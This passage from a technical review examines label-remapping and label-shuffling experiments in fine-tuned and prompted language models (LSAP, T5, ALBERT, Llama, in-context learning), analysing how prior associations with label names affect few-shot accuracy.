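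The same reasoning suggests comparing LSAP with the best version of T5 that never saw correct pairs, not with the worst:

loss from removing the pairing ≤ LSAP's accuracy − best accuracy without correct pairs

On 1-shot Snips, the best such version of T5 is the utterance-only control, so the limit is 13.8 points. The labels-only control described earlier might score higher, which would lower the limit. The limit applies only to the gain from the secondary stage. Li and Janson's mathematical guarantee does not apply to the shuffle, because they replace values inside an already trained network, while the shuffle requires new training.

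The change of format accounts for 7.8 of the 13.8 points, so labels are not the only cause. Pre-training a model on shuffled labels in the span denoising format would show whether mismatched labels do as much harm when the model also has to predict words in the request.

### Both corruptions together

If shuffling has already erased the association, remapping should lower accuracy only slightly. The table shows how much remapping changes the shuffled model's accuracy from its level with the original names.

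| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snips | +1.8 | −4.9 | −2.2 | +3.6 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| ATIS | −6.4 | −10.9 | −18.4 | −12.6 | −12.9 | −7.7 |
| TOPv2 reminder | −8.9 | −10.4 | −16.3 | −3.2 | – | – |
| TOPv2 weather | +6.3 | +2.4 | −5.5 | −1.4 | – | – |

On Snips, the changes go in both directions and average +0.9 points. At 1 shot, intact LSAP loses 23.6 points when the evaluation labels are remapped, while the shuffled model gains 1.8. If the two corruptions had separate effects, their drops would add up to 66.0 points and leave accuracy at 22.7 percent, but it is 48.1 percent. The shuffle seems to have removed whatever made the original Snips names easier to learn, including the association that plain T5 already had.

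This helps to explain the added harm. On 1-shot Snips, shuffled LSAP scores 24.8 points below plain T5 with the original names but only 5.0 points below with the remapped names (48.1 compared with 53.1). Much of the harm therefore appears only with the original names, as it would if shuffling had erased T5's earlier associations. The 5.0 points probably understate the general damage, because the misleading names also lower plain T5's score. At 4 shots, plain T5 leads by 11.7 points with the original names and 13.0 with the remapped ones, so general damage is the better explanation there.

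On ATIS, the shuffled model still loses 6.4 to 18.4 points. Mueller and colleagues found it notable that this model could apparently still rely on associations after the shuffle. They suggested that the labels in specialized datasets like ATIS resemble each other, but this would not explain the weather results, since weather is just as specialized. They left the question to future work.

The odds make the ATIS result less puzzling. Here is the factor by which remapping reduces the odds of a correct answer.

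| Model on ATIS | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAP, intact labels | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| LSAP, shuffled labels | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain T5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

At 1 and 2 shots, remapping hurts intact LSAP much more than the shuffled model, as on Snips. From 4 shots on, it roughly halves the odds for both. The 4-shot drops differ greatly in points, 10.6 for intact LSAP and 18.4 for the shuffled model, mainly because the shuffled model starts at 70.2 percent instead of 87.8. Plain T5's odds fall by factors in the same range. The drop that remains at 4 shots and above therefore doesn't seem to depend on LSAP's pairs, and has more to do with ATIS itself. Shared words in its class names and classes without training examples would both produce such a drop, even in a model with no earlier association.

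Accuracy can also drop because the classes are unequal in size. Suppose a model is unsure about 40 percent of requests and answers "flight" to all of them because it generally prefers that name. If 70 percent of those requests are about flights, this guess adds 28 points of accuracy. After a remapping that gives "flight" to a class with one percent of those requests, it adds 0.4 points. Accuracy falls by 27.6 points, even though the preference has nothing to do with the input. On Snips, the same guess would be right one time in seven both before and after the remapping.

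Shuffled pre-training labels encourage this kind of preference, because the model can still predict only how often each name appears. The preference could also raise accuracy after remapping if the favored name moved to a larger class. That might explain the mixed results on weather, where the 6.3-point gain amounts to about nine requests.

### Why the drop shrinks with more examples

On Snips, remapping the labels lowers LSAP's accuracy by 23.6 points at 1 shot but by only 0.2 points at 32 shots. The researchers attribute this to the model needing its earlier associations less when it has more examples. The same pattern could arise because accuracy approaches 100 percent with both the original and remapped labels, or because a larger training set brings more training.

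**Examples outweigh the prior.** Before fine-tuning, a model may give the old name much higher odds than the new one. Suppose each training example multiplies the odds in favor of the new name by 10. The table shows the probability of the new name for a weaker and a stronger prior.

| Examples | Odds start at 9 to 1 against | Odds start at 90 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 percent | 1.1 percent |
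| 1 | 52.6 percent | 10.0 percent |
| 2 | 91.7 percent | 52.6 percent |
| 3 | 99.1 percent | 91.7 percent |
| 4 | 99.9 percent | 99.1 percent |

The prior is a fixed obstacle, while the evidence grows with each example. A prior ten times as strong delays the recovery by exactly one example. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, develop this idea for fine-tuning in general. They define the prior barrier *B* as the logarithm of how much more the pre-trained model supports the strongest competing concept than the correct one. In the right-hand column, *B* is ln 90, or about 4.5. If each example provides evidence ε on average, then with enough examples the weight left on the competing concepts is, with high probability, at most

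(1/*m*) × exp(*B* − *n*ε/8)

where *n* is the number of examples and *m* is the share of the prior close to the correct concept. The theorem treats fine-tuning as ideal Bayesian updating, and it gives an upper limit, so it supports the general pattern without predicting how many examples Snips should need.

Ma and colleagues found that the model needed about 5 examples per class to overcome misleading label names on a set of biology texts and about 50 on news texts. They attributed the difference to a stronger prior for the news labels, which were closer to the labels in the model's intermediate training. But they made 200 passes through the data at every dataset size. The 50-shot news set has about 28 times as many sentences as the 1-shot set, so the model also trained for much longer on the 50-shot set.

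A more direct control would be to record the odds for each class before fine-tuning. If the prior explains the drop, the classes with the longest odds against their new names should recover last. Researchers could also test the model on each new example before training on it, as Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) do in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. Adding up the extra prediction loss caused by the remapping would measure the prior's total effect. For an ideal Bayesian learner with odds of 90 to 1 against the new name, this total would approach log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits, and would remain even once accuracy was high.

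**Accuracy nears its ceiling.** If two versions of a model both score above 93 percent, their accuracies can't differ by more than 7 points. The drop may then shrink only because errors have become rare. Comparing error rates helps detect this. The table shows LSAP's error rates, in percent, with the original and remapped names.

| Examples per class | Snips, original → remapped | Ratio | ATIS, original → remapped | Ratio |
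|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 → 34.9 | 3.1 | 31.3 → 67.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9.5 → 18.9 | 2.0 | 20.5 → 50.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.5 → 8.3 | 1.3 | 12.2 → 22.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 5.2 → 6.9 | 1.3 | 7.6 → 14.5 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 → 8.8 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 2.7 → 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.6 → 6.4 | 1.8 |

On Snips, remapping triples the errors at 1 shot but hardly changes them at 16 or 32, so the model does recover. On ATIS, it roughly doubles them at every number of shots. The increase on ATIS at 1 shot could not exceed a factor of 3.2, however, because the error rate was already 31.3 percent before remapping. The odds ratio has no such limit, and it does decline on ATIS between 2 and 4 shots. By both measures, the model recovers little after that, although the drop in accuracy keeps shrinking, from 10.6 to 2.8 points.

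Another way to avoid the ceiling is to measure how many more training examples the model needs to reach the same accuracy. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, did this for RoBERTa, an older language model, by comparing how much data two methods needed and averaging over the range of accuracies both could reach. They also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, the meaningful words were worth about 78 examples. On the much larger MNLI, they were worth 150 examples with an uncertainty of 252, so they may have had no benefit.

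The method shows a clear difference between the two datasets when applied to LSAP, with linear interpolation between the measured sizes. On Snips, reaching 88.7 percent takes 1 example per class with the original names and about 3.4 with the remapped ones, but reaching 96.7 percent takes 16 with either. On ATIS, reaching 79.5 percent takes 2 examples per class with the original names and about 5 with the remapped ones, and reaching 92.4 percent takes 8 and about 24. The number of extra examples needed with the remapped names on ATIS therefore grows, even though the accuracy gap in points shrinks.

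**More examples bring more training.** Mueller and colleagues largely ruled this out as an explanation on Snips by keeping the number of updates about the same at every training-set size. On ATIS, however, if a class has only one training sentence, the usual schedule lets the model practice the new name 64 times at 1 shot but only twice at 32 shots. This might preserve some of the drop for rare classes, but these classes have little effect on overall accuracy.

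Even with the same number of updates, a model trained on a smaller set gets fewer distinct sentences, each repeated more often. Fine-tuning studies have had conflicting results on whether variety or repetition is better. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered the loss on held-out data in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fewer examples and more passes gave better scores on hard reasoning tests for the same number of updates. Variety probably helps with remapped labels, because a model can memorize that one sentence goes with "Get weather" without learning that flight requests do. If the drop stayed near 23.6 points after longer training of the remapped 1-shot model, more training on the same examples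 would not be enough to remove it.

The evidence from Snips favors the researchers' explanation. On ATIS, the early recovery is real, but the drop later shrinks mostly because errors fall overall.

### What the drops allow one to conclude

A fine-tuned model may show no drop even if it had learned input-label associations in pre-training. Remapping changes LSAP's accuracy on Snips by 0.0 points at 16 shots, but the same pre-trained model's accuracy falls by 23.6 points at 1 shot. The association therefore existed before fine-tuning, but at 16 shots the examples overcame it and the model no longer needed the original label names.

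What a small drop shows also depends on how much scores vary between runs. If the remapped runs vary as much as the original ones, the 95 percent interval for LSAP's drop on 16-shot Snips extends only about 0.6 points either way, so a small measured drop would make a large effect of the names unlikely. On 1-shot ATIS, plain T5 varies so much that even a measured drop of zero wouldn't rule out a large effect. And if a model already scores close to chance, its score can't drop much, whatever it has learned.

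If shuffling causes no drop, the result is informative only if the model trained on intact labels showed a gain. Krishna and colleagues got similar scores on other tasks after training on correct and incorrect review ratings, but this is evidence about the pairing of reviews with ratings only if training on the correct ratings had helped.

| Pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Remapping hurts plain T5 and LSAP about equally | Original pre-training is enough to explain the sensitivity to names |
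| Remapping hurts LSAP more than both plain T5 and a control in the same format, on any scale | The labels in the secondary stage made the model more sensitive to names |
| LSAP's lead over plain T5 survives remapping | Some of the gain does not need the original names, but it may still come from correct pairs |
| LSAP's lead disappears or reverses after remapping | The advantage at that few-shot size depended on suitable names |
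| Shuffling lowers LSAP to the level of the best control without correct pairs | The gain over that control needed correct pairs |
| Shuffling lowers LSAP below plain T5 | Mismatched training did harm, and the raw drop overstates the benefit of correct pairs |
| Remapping has no effect after shuffling | The shuffled model has no measurable preference for the original names on that dataset |
| Remapping still hurts after shuffling | Older associations, a preference for certain names or patterns in the dataset may remain |
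| The drop shrinks in points, but the error ratio and the odds factor stay level | Errors have become rarer, with no sign that the names matter less |
| Remapping causes no drop, and the interval is narrow | The examples were enough to learn the new names, though an earlier association may have existed |
| Shuffling causes no drop, although the intact model showed a clear gain | The gain did not need correct pairs |
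| No drop, and the interval is wide or accuracy is close to chance | No conclusion |

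## What other renaming experiments on fine-tuned models found

In most experiments on other tasks, label names matter little once a model has thousands of training examples. Results with few examples vary more. When Mueller and colleagues remapped the labels in Snips, performance dropped most at the smallest training size, one example per class. In two of the experiments below, the effect of bad names seems to start small and grow before it shrinks, probably because the models could hardly do the task before fine-tuning, so bad names could not make them much worse.

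### Six pairs of words for one ranking task

In *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) fine-tuned T5 to judge search results. The input was a query, a passage and the word "Relevant:", and T5 had to write "true" or "false". To rank the passages, they compared the model's scores for only those two words and sorted the passages by the probability of "true". Their data came from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages from the search engine Bing, with about one relevant passage per query.

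They then replaced the two words with less suitable pairs. If T5 was using what it had already learned about "true" and "false", the rankings should get worse, and meaningless word fragments should give the worst results. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, so 1/2 for second place, or zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. In the two smaller training sets, half the examples are relevant and half are irrelevant. The intervals are 95 percent confidence intervals over five runs, each with a new sample of examples.

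| Kind of pair | Relevant | Not relevant | 2,000 examples | 20,000 examples | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | false | 0.238 ± 0.025 | 0.261 ± 0.011 | 0.355 |
| Reversed | false | true | 0.222 ± 0.014 | 0.235 ± 0.021 | 0.340 |
| Opposites | hot | cold | 0.205 ± 0.032 | 0.216 ± 0.013 | 0.353 |
| Related words | apple | orange | 0.217 ± 0.024 | 0.234 ± 0.005 | 0.358 |
| Unrelated words | hot | orange | 0.202 ± 0.021 | 0.212 ± 0.001 | 0.351 |
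| Word fragments | ab | de | 0.163 ± 0.027 | 0.151 ± 0.046 | 0.348 |

With both smaller training sets, the reversed words scored higher than the unrelated words "hot" and "orange", even though the reversed pair was the most misleading. They scored much higher than the fragments, which fell below BM25, a standard word-matching method that scores 0.184 without training. The intervals at 2,000 examples mostly overlap, so the order there is uncertain. At 20,000, the intervals for the reversed and unrelated words have a small gap between them.

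A model that still used the reversed words' old meanings would have ranked the relevant passages last and scored close to zero. T5 had therefore learned the reversal from 1,000 examples of each kind. This may be fairly easy with only two classes. T5 already treats "true" and "false" as opposite answers, and either one fits naturally after "Relevant:", so it only has to switch them. It can't do this with "hot" and "orange". Nor can it do this when the names of seven Snips classes are exchanged, so this result may not carry over to tasks with many classes.

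Besides carrying no meaning, the fragments put T5 at a disadvantage by making it output pieces of words in a position where they never appeared in pre-training. Nogueira and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

The next table gives the loss from each pair as a percentage of the score with the original words.

| Kind of pair | 2,000 examples | 20,000 examples | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
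| Reversed | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Opposites | 14 | 17 | 1 |
| Related words | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Unrelated words | 15 | 19 | 1 |
| Word fragments | 32 | 42 | 2 |

Every loss is larger at 20,000 examples than at 2,000. None of the increases is clearly beyond the noise, and all five depend on the same two baseline scores, so they are weak evidence that the losses grow with more examples and no evidence that they steadily decline over that range. T5 improved most from the additional examples with the original words, less with the others, and not at all with the fragments.

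On the full data, the losses almost disappear. The reversed words still lower the score by 0.015, more than any other pair, but the full-data scores have no intervals. A change in training settings alone moved the score with the original words from 0.363 to 0.355, so a gap of 0.015 could be partly chance. The full-data models also trained on about 10 million examples, counting repeats, compared with 60,000 for the middle size. As with the biology and news texts of Ma and colleagues, the recovery could come from the extra training as well as the extra data.

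The experiment also included BERT, which has no output words and learns a new output layer from scratch. With 2,000 examples, BERT scored 0.127, which was 0.111 less than T5. Nogueira and colleagues attributed T5's advantage to knowledge stored in the part of the network that generates text. T5 still led by 0.095 with the reversed words and by 0.075 with the unrelated ones, which suggests that this knowledge was not mainly about "true" and "false". With 20,000 examples, however, the unrelated words reduced T5's lead of 0.060 by 0.049. The comparison is uneven because the researchers gave BERT a learning rate a thousand times lower than T5's for the same three passes through the data, so BERT may simply have needed more training.

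In *RankT5*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2022) later checked the full-data result on a larger T5 model, with about 530,000 training queries. Their model ranks passages by the raw output value of a single token, and training raises that value for the relevant passage above the values for 35 others. The model scored 0.4277 and 0.4272 with two unused placeholder tokens. With the word "true", it scored 0.4230, or 0.4279 when they put "Relevant:" back at the end of the input. They concluded that the choice of token makes no difference with enough data.

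That conclusion doesn't extend to reversed names, because with only one token there is no second name to exchange it with, and training can push its value up or down as needed. Zhuang and colleagues also built a version without T5's decoder, the part that writes words, and its results are more informative. It scored 0.4305 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.4278 for the full model, and 0.5620 on a second dataset, compared with 0.5687. With half a million queries, a ranking model seems to need no output words. The paper left open whether the same holds with little data.

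### Yes, no and their near-synonyms

Webson and Pavlick, in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, used much smaller training sets, from 4 to 256 examples in total, so their 32-shot models saw about 16 examples of each class. The main task was RTE, in which the model decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second. They tested ALBERT, a language model with 235 million parameters, and T0, a relative of T5 that had already been trained to follow written instructions on more than 60 datasets, none of them for this kind of task.

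They kept the wording of the question fixed and varied the two answer words:

- "yes" for implied and "no" for not implied
- words with a similar sense, such as "true" and "false" or "agree" and "disagree"
- arbitrary words, such as "cat" and "dog"
- reversed words, such as "no" for implied and "yes" for not implied

Both models learned far faster with "yes" and "no" than with arbitrary or reversed words. For ALBERT at 32 shots, with the question that worked best, median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the two words reversed. Each median rests on only four runs, but the gap is large compared with the 6.3-point standard deviation the researchers report for ALBERT at this size. On Snips, also with 16 examples per class, remapping did not hurt LSAP's performance. The number of examples a model needs to overcome bad label names therefore depends heavily on the task,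 and judging whether one sentence implies another is much harder than telling a music request from a weather request.

ALBERT's drop also can't have been largest with the fewest examples. Without fine-tuning, the model scored only slightly better than chance on RTE. With two possible answers, swapping the two label words would turn an accuracy of 52 percent into 48, so the gap must have been small at zero shots and grown to 22.2 points by 32 shots. Suitable label names seem to have helped ALBERT learn the task faster, rather than giving it answers it already knew. Plain T5 may show a milder form of the same effect on the TOPv2 reminder data, where the drop also grew at first.

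The results with near-synonyms make any drop in performance harder to interpret. "Agree" and "disagree" mean almost the same as "yes" and "no" in this task, yet models learned much more slowly with them and did not catch up until 256 shots. Since the meanings are so close, part of the advantage of "yes" and "no" must come from the words themselves, perhaps because they so often follow questions in ordinary text. Some of the drop that Mueller and colleagues measured may likewise come from losing a familiar string rather than its meaning.

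The wording of the question mattered less than the answer words. T0 often learned much faster when the question was whether the paragraph starts with "the" and the answers were "yes" and "no" than when the question matched the task and the answers were "cat" and "dog". A model that interpreted the first question literally would have had to unlearn its answer. Webson and Pavlick take this as evidence against the idea that models interpret prompts as instructions. It also suggests that the useful association was a loose one between "yes" and any pair of sentences that agree, regardless of the question in the prompt. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the prompt often made performance worse.

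The models had surprising difficulty learning arbitrary pairs of names. With many of these pairs, median accuracy was still no higher than about 60 percent at 64 shots, even with a clear question. The researchers compare this with a psychology experiment in which adults learned to match the larger of two quantities to one shape and the smaller to another, reaching 60 percent accuracy within 18 trials. The comparison is loose because judging which quantity is larger is simpler than judging implication. But the models could go over the same sentences many times, while the adults saw each trial once.

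### Labels without meaning

Replacing label names with arbitrary ones does not always lower performance, even with few training examples. *Towards Few-shot Entity Recognition in Document Images* (2022) describes LASER, a model that writes out labels for parts of a scanned document. On receipts, the researchers replaced labels such as "menu" and "total" with the letters w, x, y and z. The F1 score was 45.8 with the letters and 46.2 with the original names. The scores have standard deviations of more than 3 points, so this difference is no evidence of an effect. On forms with the labels "header", "question" and "answer", precision stayed almost the same and recall fell from 35.2 to 33.5, with a standard deviation of at least 7.

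The researchers nevertheless concluded that the meanings of the label names are useful. Their figures for meaningless letters give little support for this, although results also varied when they tried other sets of sensible names. The effect may be small because LASER had little earlier training in connecting such labels with text. Without its intermediate training, the name-finding model of Ma and colleagues also gained very little from label names.

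The names in that intermediate stage can matter too. For the same kind of task, *Large-Scale Label Interpretation Learning for Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2024) compared three ways of writing the labels. For example, the label for politicians was a random two-letter code ("EX"), a short name ("politician") or a long description ("politicians such as presidents, senators, and other government officials"). Models generalized better from few examples when the labels were more expressive and when there were more distinct types. The random codes resemble the nonsense-names control that nobody has run on LSAP. The result suggests that consistent pairing alone would not give LSAP its full advantage, although finding names in a text is a different task from classifying a whole request.

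Two-letter codes and single letters still appear in a language model's pre-training data. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023) used stricter neutral names, adding one new word per class to the model's vocabulary. Each word had a random starting vector, so it carried no associations from pre-training. In a second condition, the researchers swapped the original names so that every class had the wrong one. They trained the model on descriptions of the classes instead of ordinary labeled examples.

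Before this training, the smaller and larger versions of the model averaged 54.7 and 58.8 percent over nine datasets with the correct names. The researchers concluded that training on the descriptions can partly make up for poor names, at least enough to improve on those scores. It would be useful to add new words with random vectors to Mueller's experiment, because they remove familiarity as well as meaning. Ordinary nonsense names such as "dax wug" consist of pieces that T5 has seen in other words. Each new word would also be a single token, which removes differences in name length.

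### A model that can already do the task

Berdichevsky and colleagues tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on the RTE task that had been so difficult for ALBERT. In the prompt, they told the model which symbol stood for which class and asked it to reply with one symbol. They measured accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the full training set of about 2,400 examples. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs for the fine-tuned results.

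| Implied | Not implied | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.6 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 89.1 | 94.4 ± 0.2 |
| A | B | 91.3 | 94.5 ± 0.3 |
| B | A | 90.2 | 94.2 ± 0.3 |
| Y | N | 85.5 | 95.4 ± 0.7 |
| N | Y | 44.7 | 94.0 ± 0.2 |

Exchanging "Y" and "N" lowered the score by 40.8 points before fine-tuning and by 1.4 points after it. Changing the order of the digits or the plain letters made at most a 1.5-point difference even before fine-tuning, so the large drop came from what "Y" and "N" usually mean. Unlike with ALBERT, the effect was very large with no examples, because the model could already do the task and already had strong tendencies in how it answered.

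The model did not always follow those habits. If it had ignored the new mapping completely, it would have been right only on the 14.5 percent of questions it had got wrong before. Its score of 44.7 percent is about what we would expect if it followed the prompt two times in five and its usual habit otherwise, assuming it judged the sentences equally well in both cases. Before fine-tuning, the suitable letters "Y" and "N" scored 5.8 points lower than "A" and "B", which have no connection with the task.

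The 1.4-point difference that remains after fine-tuning amounts to about four questions in a validation set of roughly 300. The researchers chose the training checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, so the scores after fine-tuning are probably a little too high for every mapping. They concluded that fine-tuning effectively suppresses sensitivity to the choice of symbols, which is a fair description for this dataset. All three researchers work at Dream Security, and they ran the test as a robustness check on their own classification method, SALSA.

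The two RTE experiments differ too much to join their gaps, 22.2 points at 32 examples and 1.4 at 2,400, into one curve. Llama 3.3 is about 300 times the size of ALBERT, and its prompt explains the renaming, which ALBERT had to infer from the examples. Berdichevsky and colleagues tested nothing between zero and the full training set, so their results don't show how many examples the recovery took. A few dozen might be enough for a model as capable as Llama 3.3.

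### Swapping bird names without retraining

Onda, Bailey and Farrell report the largest drop, from 86.3 to 0.1 percent, in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, after swapping the names of 200 bird species. They swapped the names only at test time, so neither the original model nor the fine-tuned versions had a chance to learn the new ones. The result therefore belongs with the test-time renamings discussed earlier, not with Mueller's remapping.

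The model turns each photograph and each line of text into a vector and picks the text whose vector is closest to the photograph's. The text for one species might read "a photo of a Kentucky Warbler with" followed by a list of attributes such as a black crown and yellow spectacles. The swap keeps each species' attributes but replaces its name with another bird's. A model that relies on names will match a photograph of a Kentucky warbler with whichever text contains "Kentucky Warbler", which is scored as wrong. Guessing at random among 200 texts would be right 0.5 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 0.1 percent means that the model almost always relied on the names rather than the attributes.

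From the attributes alone, with no names in the text, the model picked the right species for 34.4 percent of the photographs. A version fine-tuned with the name's contribution switched off half the time reached 46.3 percent on the same test. When the attributes and names disagreed, however, this version still followed the attributes in only 0.2 percent of cases. These figures come from a single training run of each version, but the effect is so large that this hardly matters. The same swap on 348 other classes of birds lowered the original model's accuracy from 82.8 to 0.2 percent.

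None of these results show how hard it would be to relearn the names. One renaming lowered Llama 3.3's score by 40.8 points before fine-tuning and by 1.4 after. A fall of 86 points at test time could likewise shrink to almost nothing after training. To find out, the researchers would have to exchange the species' names in the training captions as well, fine-tune on a few photographs of each species and test with the same exchanged names. The number of photographs needed to get back to 86 percent would measure the strength of the old associations.

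### Shuffling reasons and keeping the verdicts

Another fine-tuning experiment is closer to Mueller's other corruption. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to judge whether prompts are safe. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the training target was only a verdict, but matched it when the target also included a reason written by another model. To find out why the reasons helped, the researchers paired each training prompt with a reason written for a different prompt and left the verdicts correct.

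LoRA scored 81.1 percent and kept 60 percent of the benefit when the reasons were shuffled among prompts with the same verdict. When they were shuffled among all prompts, it scored 80.3 percent and kept 42 percent. Shuffling among all prompts often paired a verdict with a reason that contradicted it, since a classifier could recover the verdict from the original reasons alone in 97.5 percent of cases. A good part of the benefit therefore didn't require the reason to fit the prompt or even the verdict, which makes it a plausible example of independent information. The difference between the two shuffles is less certain, because it is only 0.8 points and the scores have spreads of 0.9 and 2.0.

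LSAP performed worse than plain T5 after Mueller's shuffle, but LoRA performed better with this shuffle than with training on verdicts alone. This is probably because every prompt still had its correct verdict, so the model had to read the prompt to predict the verdict, whatever came with it.

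## How the test changes when a model is prompted instead of fine-tuned

Labels can also be wrong in a prompt. Instead of fine-tuning a model on a few labeled examples, a user can put them before a new request and let the model continue the pattern. This method, called in-context learning, doesn't change the weights, so the associations from pre-training stay as they were, and whatever the model learns from the examples is gone when the prompt ends.

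Researchers corrupt the examples in a prompt in much the same way, by giving them random labels or exchanging the class names, but results from fine-tuning may not hold for prompting. Krishna Kumar, for instance, cites Mueller and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment to support the view that label names are fixed "semantic anchors" for prompted models. Yet in that experiment, fine-tuned LSAP learned the exchanged names on Snips almost completely from four examples per class.

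### Random labels in the prompt

The best-known result seems to suggest that labels hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models of up to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of calculating the answer, on up to 26 datasets. They gave the models 16 examples with labels drawn at random from the list of classes. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

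When the model had to produce the label itself, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the real list. The model therefore benefited from seeing which labels were available, even when they were paired with the wrong inputs. This information is independent of how inputs and labels are paired, and Min and colleagues concluded that most of the gain from examples came from such information.

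A model can ignore the input-label pairs in its prompt because it has already learned better ones. Min and colleagues suggested that it learns in pre-training to connect a positive review with the word "positive", and that the examples in the prompt mainly indicate the task. If so, the model relies heavily on input-label associations from pre-training rather than those in the prompt. Their result gives no reason to expect shuffled pre-training labels to be harmless, and in LSAP's case they lowered performance by 42.4 points.

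The small average also hides large differences between tasks. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels, *s*, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁*s*

Across 17 datasets, the slope β₁ was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. Low slopes were common on tasks that the models could barely do, where accuracy had little room to fall.

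With two classes, this slope combines two effects. Going from all correct to half correct removes the association, while going from half correct to none teaches the opposite one. Yoo and colleagues also measured the first effect separately, as a share of the benefit from examples:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without examples)

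If a model scores 50 percent without examples, 80 with correct labels and 74 with random ones, random labels remove 6 of the 30 points gained from the examples, or 20 percent. Random labels can also change the class frequencies when the classes are unequal. On several datasets with unequal classes, balancing the examples reduced the slope, but it was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another.

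Accuracy can miss an effect because it counts a correct answer the same whether the model is barely or almost completely sure of it. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore also measured probabilities. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood of LLaMa-2-70B's label predictions by 0.51, as if each label's probability had been multiplied by 0.60. The drop grew as the prompt got longer, which may be one reason Min and colleagues saw so little effect with 16 examples.

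Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models can learn a new association from a prompt alone. They used private messages between two of the researchers, which no model could have seen in training, and asked the models which of the two had written each message. All but one of the models did better than chance.

### What the model does with the examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this kind of learning inside three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used two classes, often with arbitrary names such as "foo" and "bar", and found roughly these steps:

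1. As the model reads an example, about twenty attention heads (parts of the network that move information between positions) copy the class of the sentence to the position of its label.
2. When it reaches the new sentence, the model works out that sentence's class.
3. About ninety later heads look for labels with a matching class and copy them toward the answer.

The pairing of sentences with labels matters in this process. In one test with six examples, replacing one sentence with a sentence from the other class, while keeping the original label, reduced the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence from the same class had almost no effect.

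When the labels were meaningful words, the same types of heads produced the part of the answer that followed the examples. The part that followed the words' ordinary meaning came from elsewhere in the network. This fits the idea that a prompt adds a second source of evidence that competes with the old association. Fine-tuning can change the association itself.

### Exchanged labels and model size

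In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models follow their prior knowledge or the labels in the prompt when the two conflict. They put 16 examples of each class in the prompt and swapped the labels on a growing share of them. The test set kept its original labels, so a model that judged every text correctly and always followed the swapped labels would score zero.

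The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent when every label in the prompt was swapped. Small models' accuracy changed much less and often stayed above 50 percent. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the meaning of a label. Extra training to follow instructions made overriding it harder. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31 percent, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

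Wei and colleagues also tried the unrelated label names "foo" and "bar". On SST-2, the medium-sized text-curie-001 scored up to 74 points higher with these names than with the original names exchanged, when both were scored against the labels in the prompt. The model could learn new names from the examples, but it could not learn to use the original names with their meanings reversed.

Kossen and colleagues disagree that small models ignore exchanged labels. In their tests, models of all sizes learned the exchanged labels well enough to beat chance, but then reached a plateau at which they were less certain than with the original labels. On SST-2, the gap was smaller for LLaMa-2-70B than for the 7B version (0.17 compared with 0.52). On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, the gap was larger for the 70B model (1.00 compared with 0.75). Telling the models about the exchange helped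 at first, but not once they had seen many examples. Longer prompts might end the plateau, but the prompts had reached the models' length limits.

Gao and Gao's results also point to a gradual change. They found a group of attention heads that work against the most recent label and, when labels are real words, against the words' ordinary meaning. In models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this second effect was stronger where the model followed exchanged labels more.

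### Why more examples seem to make accuracy worse

Krishna Kumar repeated the exchange on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with eight tasks and 1 to 8 examples in the prompt. On SST-2, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell steadily as the number of exchanged examples grew. This looks like the reverse of the fine-tuning results, where more examples helped LSAP recover.

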